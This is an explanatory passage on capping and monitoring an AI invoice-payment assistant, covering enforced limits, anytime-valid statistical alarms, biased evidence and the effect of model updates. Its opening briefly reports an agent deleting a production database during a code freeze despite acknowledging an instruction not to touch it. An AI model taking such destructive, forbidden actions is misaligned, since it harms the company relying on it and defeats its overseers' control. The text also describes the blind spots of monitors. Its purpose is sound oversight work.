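A hard limit fails if no software enforces it. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it. Nothing in the software enforced the freeze, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). The paper also reports an enforcement defect in the system it had proved safe, which operators couldn't have noticed because everything they could inspect was correct. A good way to find such defects is to delete the enforcement and see whether a test fails. The invoice company could confirm in its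 test system that the software refuses a $6,001 payment, then remove the limit and confirm that the same test fails.

Many harms don't have a quantity that software can cap. One email can reveal every employee's salary, so a limit of one email a day does little to keep salaries private. The assistant could also pay the right amount to the wrong registered supplier, make a false entry in the accounts or send a supplier an insulting reply without exceeding any limit in the table. Taking away its access to email would prevent some of these harms, but also useful work. Rules that depend on a run's history can be more selective, if someone has written one for that harm. A cap also can't make the assistant do something it has left out, such as paying a supplier on time.

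### Monitoring after release

Once the assistant is in use, the company can check the payments it makes and raise an alarm if too many are wrong. An ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if it is run once, at a time chosen in advance. Twelve separate monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. The company therefore needs a test whose false-alarm rate holds however often it checks.

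One such test works like a bet. Suppose the company wants an alarm if more than 0.1% of invoices are faulty. It starts with an imaginary balance of $1, multiplies it by 10 after each faulty invoice and by about 0.991 after each correct one, and raises the alarm if the balance reaches $20. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a fault rate of 1% divided by its probability at 0.1% (1% / 0.1% = 10 and 99% / 99.9% ≈ 0.991). If the chance of a fault never exceeds 0.1%, whatever happened before, the balance doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it *ever* reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. Two faulty invoices among the first 179 would trigger the alarm.

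Opoku and Banahene use the same inequality for an alarm that can stop a run before it finishes. Running a similar test against every possible fault rate, and keeping the rates not yet rejected, gives a **confidence sequence**, which is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that uses such sequences to test whether a system's risk remains acceptable throughout its deployment.

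A long good record can delay the alarm. After 500 correct invoices, the balance is down to about one cent, and it takes four faulty invoices in quick succession to reach $20. The company could reset the balance to $1 whenever it falls below that. Two faulty invoices close together would then always trigger the alarm, but false alarms would eventually be certain. At a true fault rate of 0.1%, there would be roughly one a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as this kind of trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms.

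Most of the effort goes into finding out which invoices were faulty. If a person checks a random tenth of all invoices, the alarm takes about ten times as long to go off. Some mistakes are discovered only when a supplier complains weeks later, and by then the money may be gone.

The assistant's own decisions can also bias the evidence. If it pays only the invoices it considers safe, the record leaves out the rest. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) aims for a guarantee that holds at every moment for one deployment. It warns that adding a sequential test afterwards to the released outputs is invalid. The rule for each case must depend only on earlier results. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies this principle in a monitor that remains valid however the risk drifts. It also shows that methods that get feedback only on the outputs they release can learn that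 a type of case has become risky only by letting some mistakes through.

### Why updates restart the evidence

Evidence about one version of a system doesn't automatically apply to the next. *CELEUS* (2026), a model-testing method whose results are valid at any time, assumes that the model is fixed before testers draw the cases. If the provider replaces the model, the company's alarm can keep running, because it tests whether the current fault rate is acceptable, regardless of version. But an upper bound based on the old version's fault-free record doesn't apply to the new one.

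At 500 invoices a month, the company needs six months without a fault to reach an upper bound of 0.1% by the 3/n rule. If the provider then replaces the model, the bound after one month without a fault on the new version is 0.6%. With a new model every three months, the company never has more than 1,500 invoices from one version, so the bound can't fall below about 0.2%. A confidence sequence would give a somewhat higher bound, because it has to hold at every moment.

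Changes to tools and users have the same effect, but it is harder to tell when they happened. A bank may change the format of its replies, or fraudsters may start sending a new kind of invoice. If the system has persistent memory, every new note it saves is also a change. Retesting helps only with changes the company knows about, and *Agentic Security* warns that a model provider may alter its safety measures without notice.
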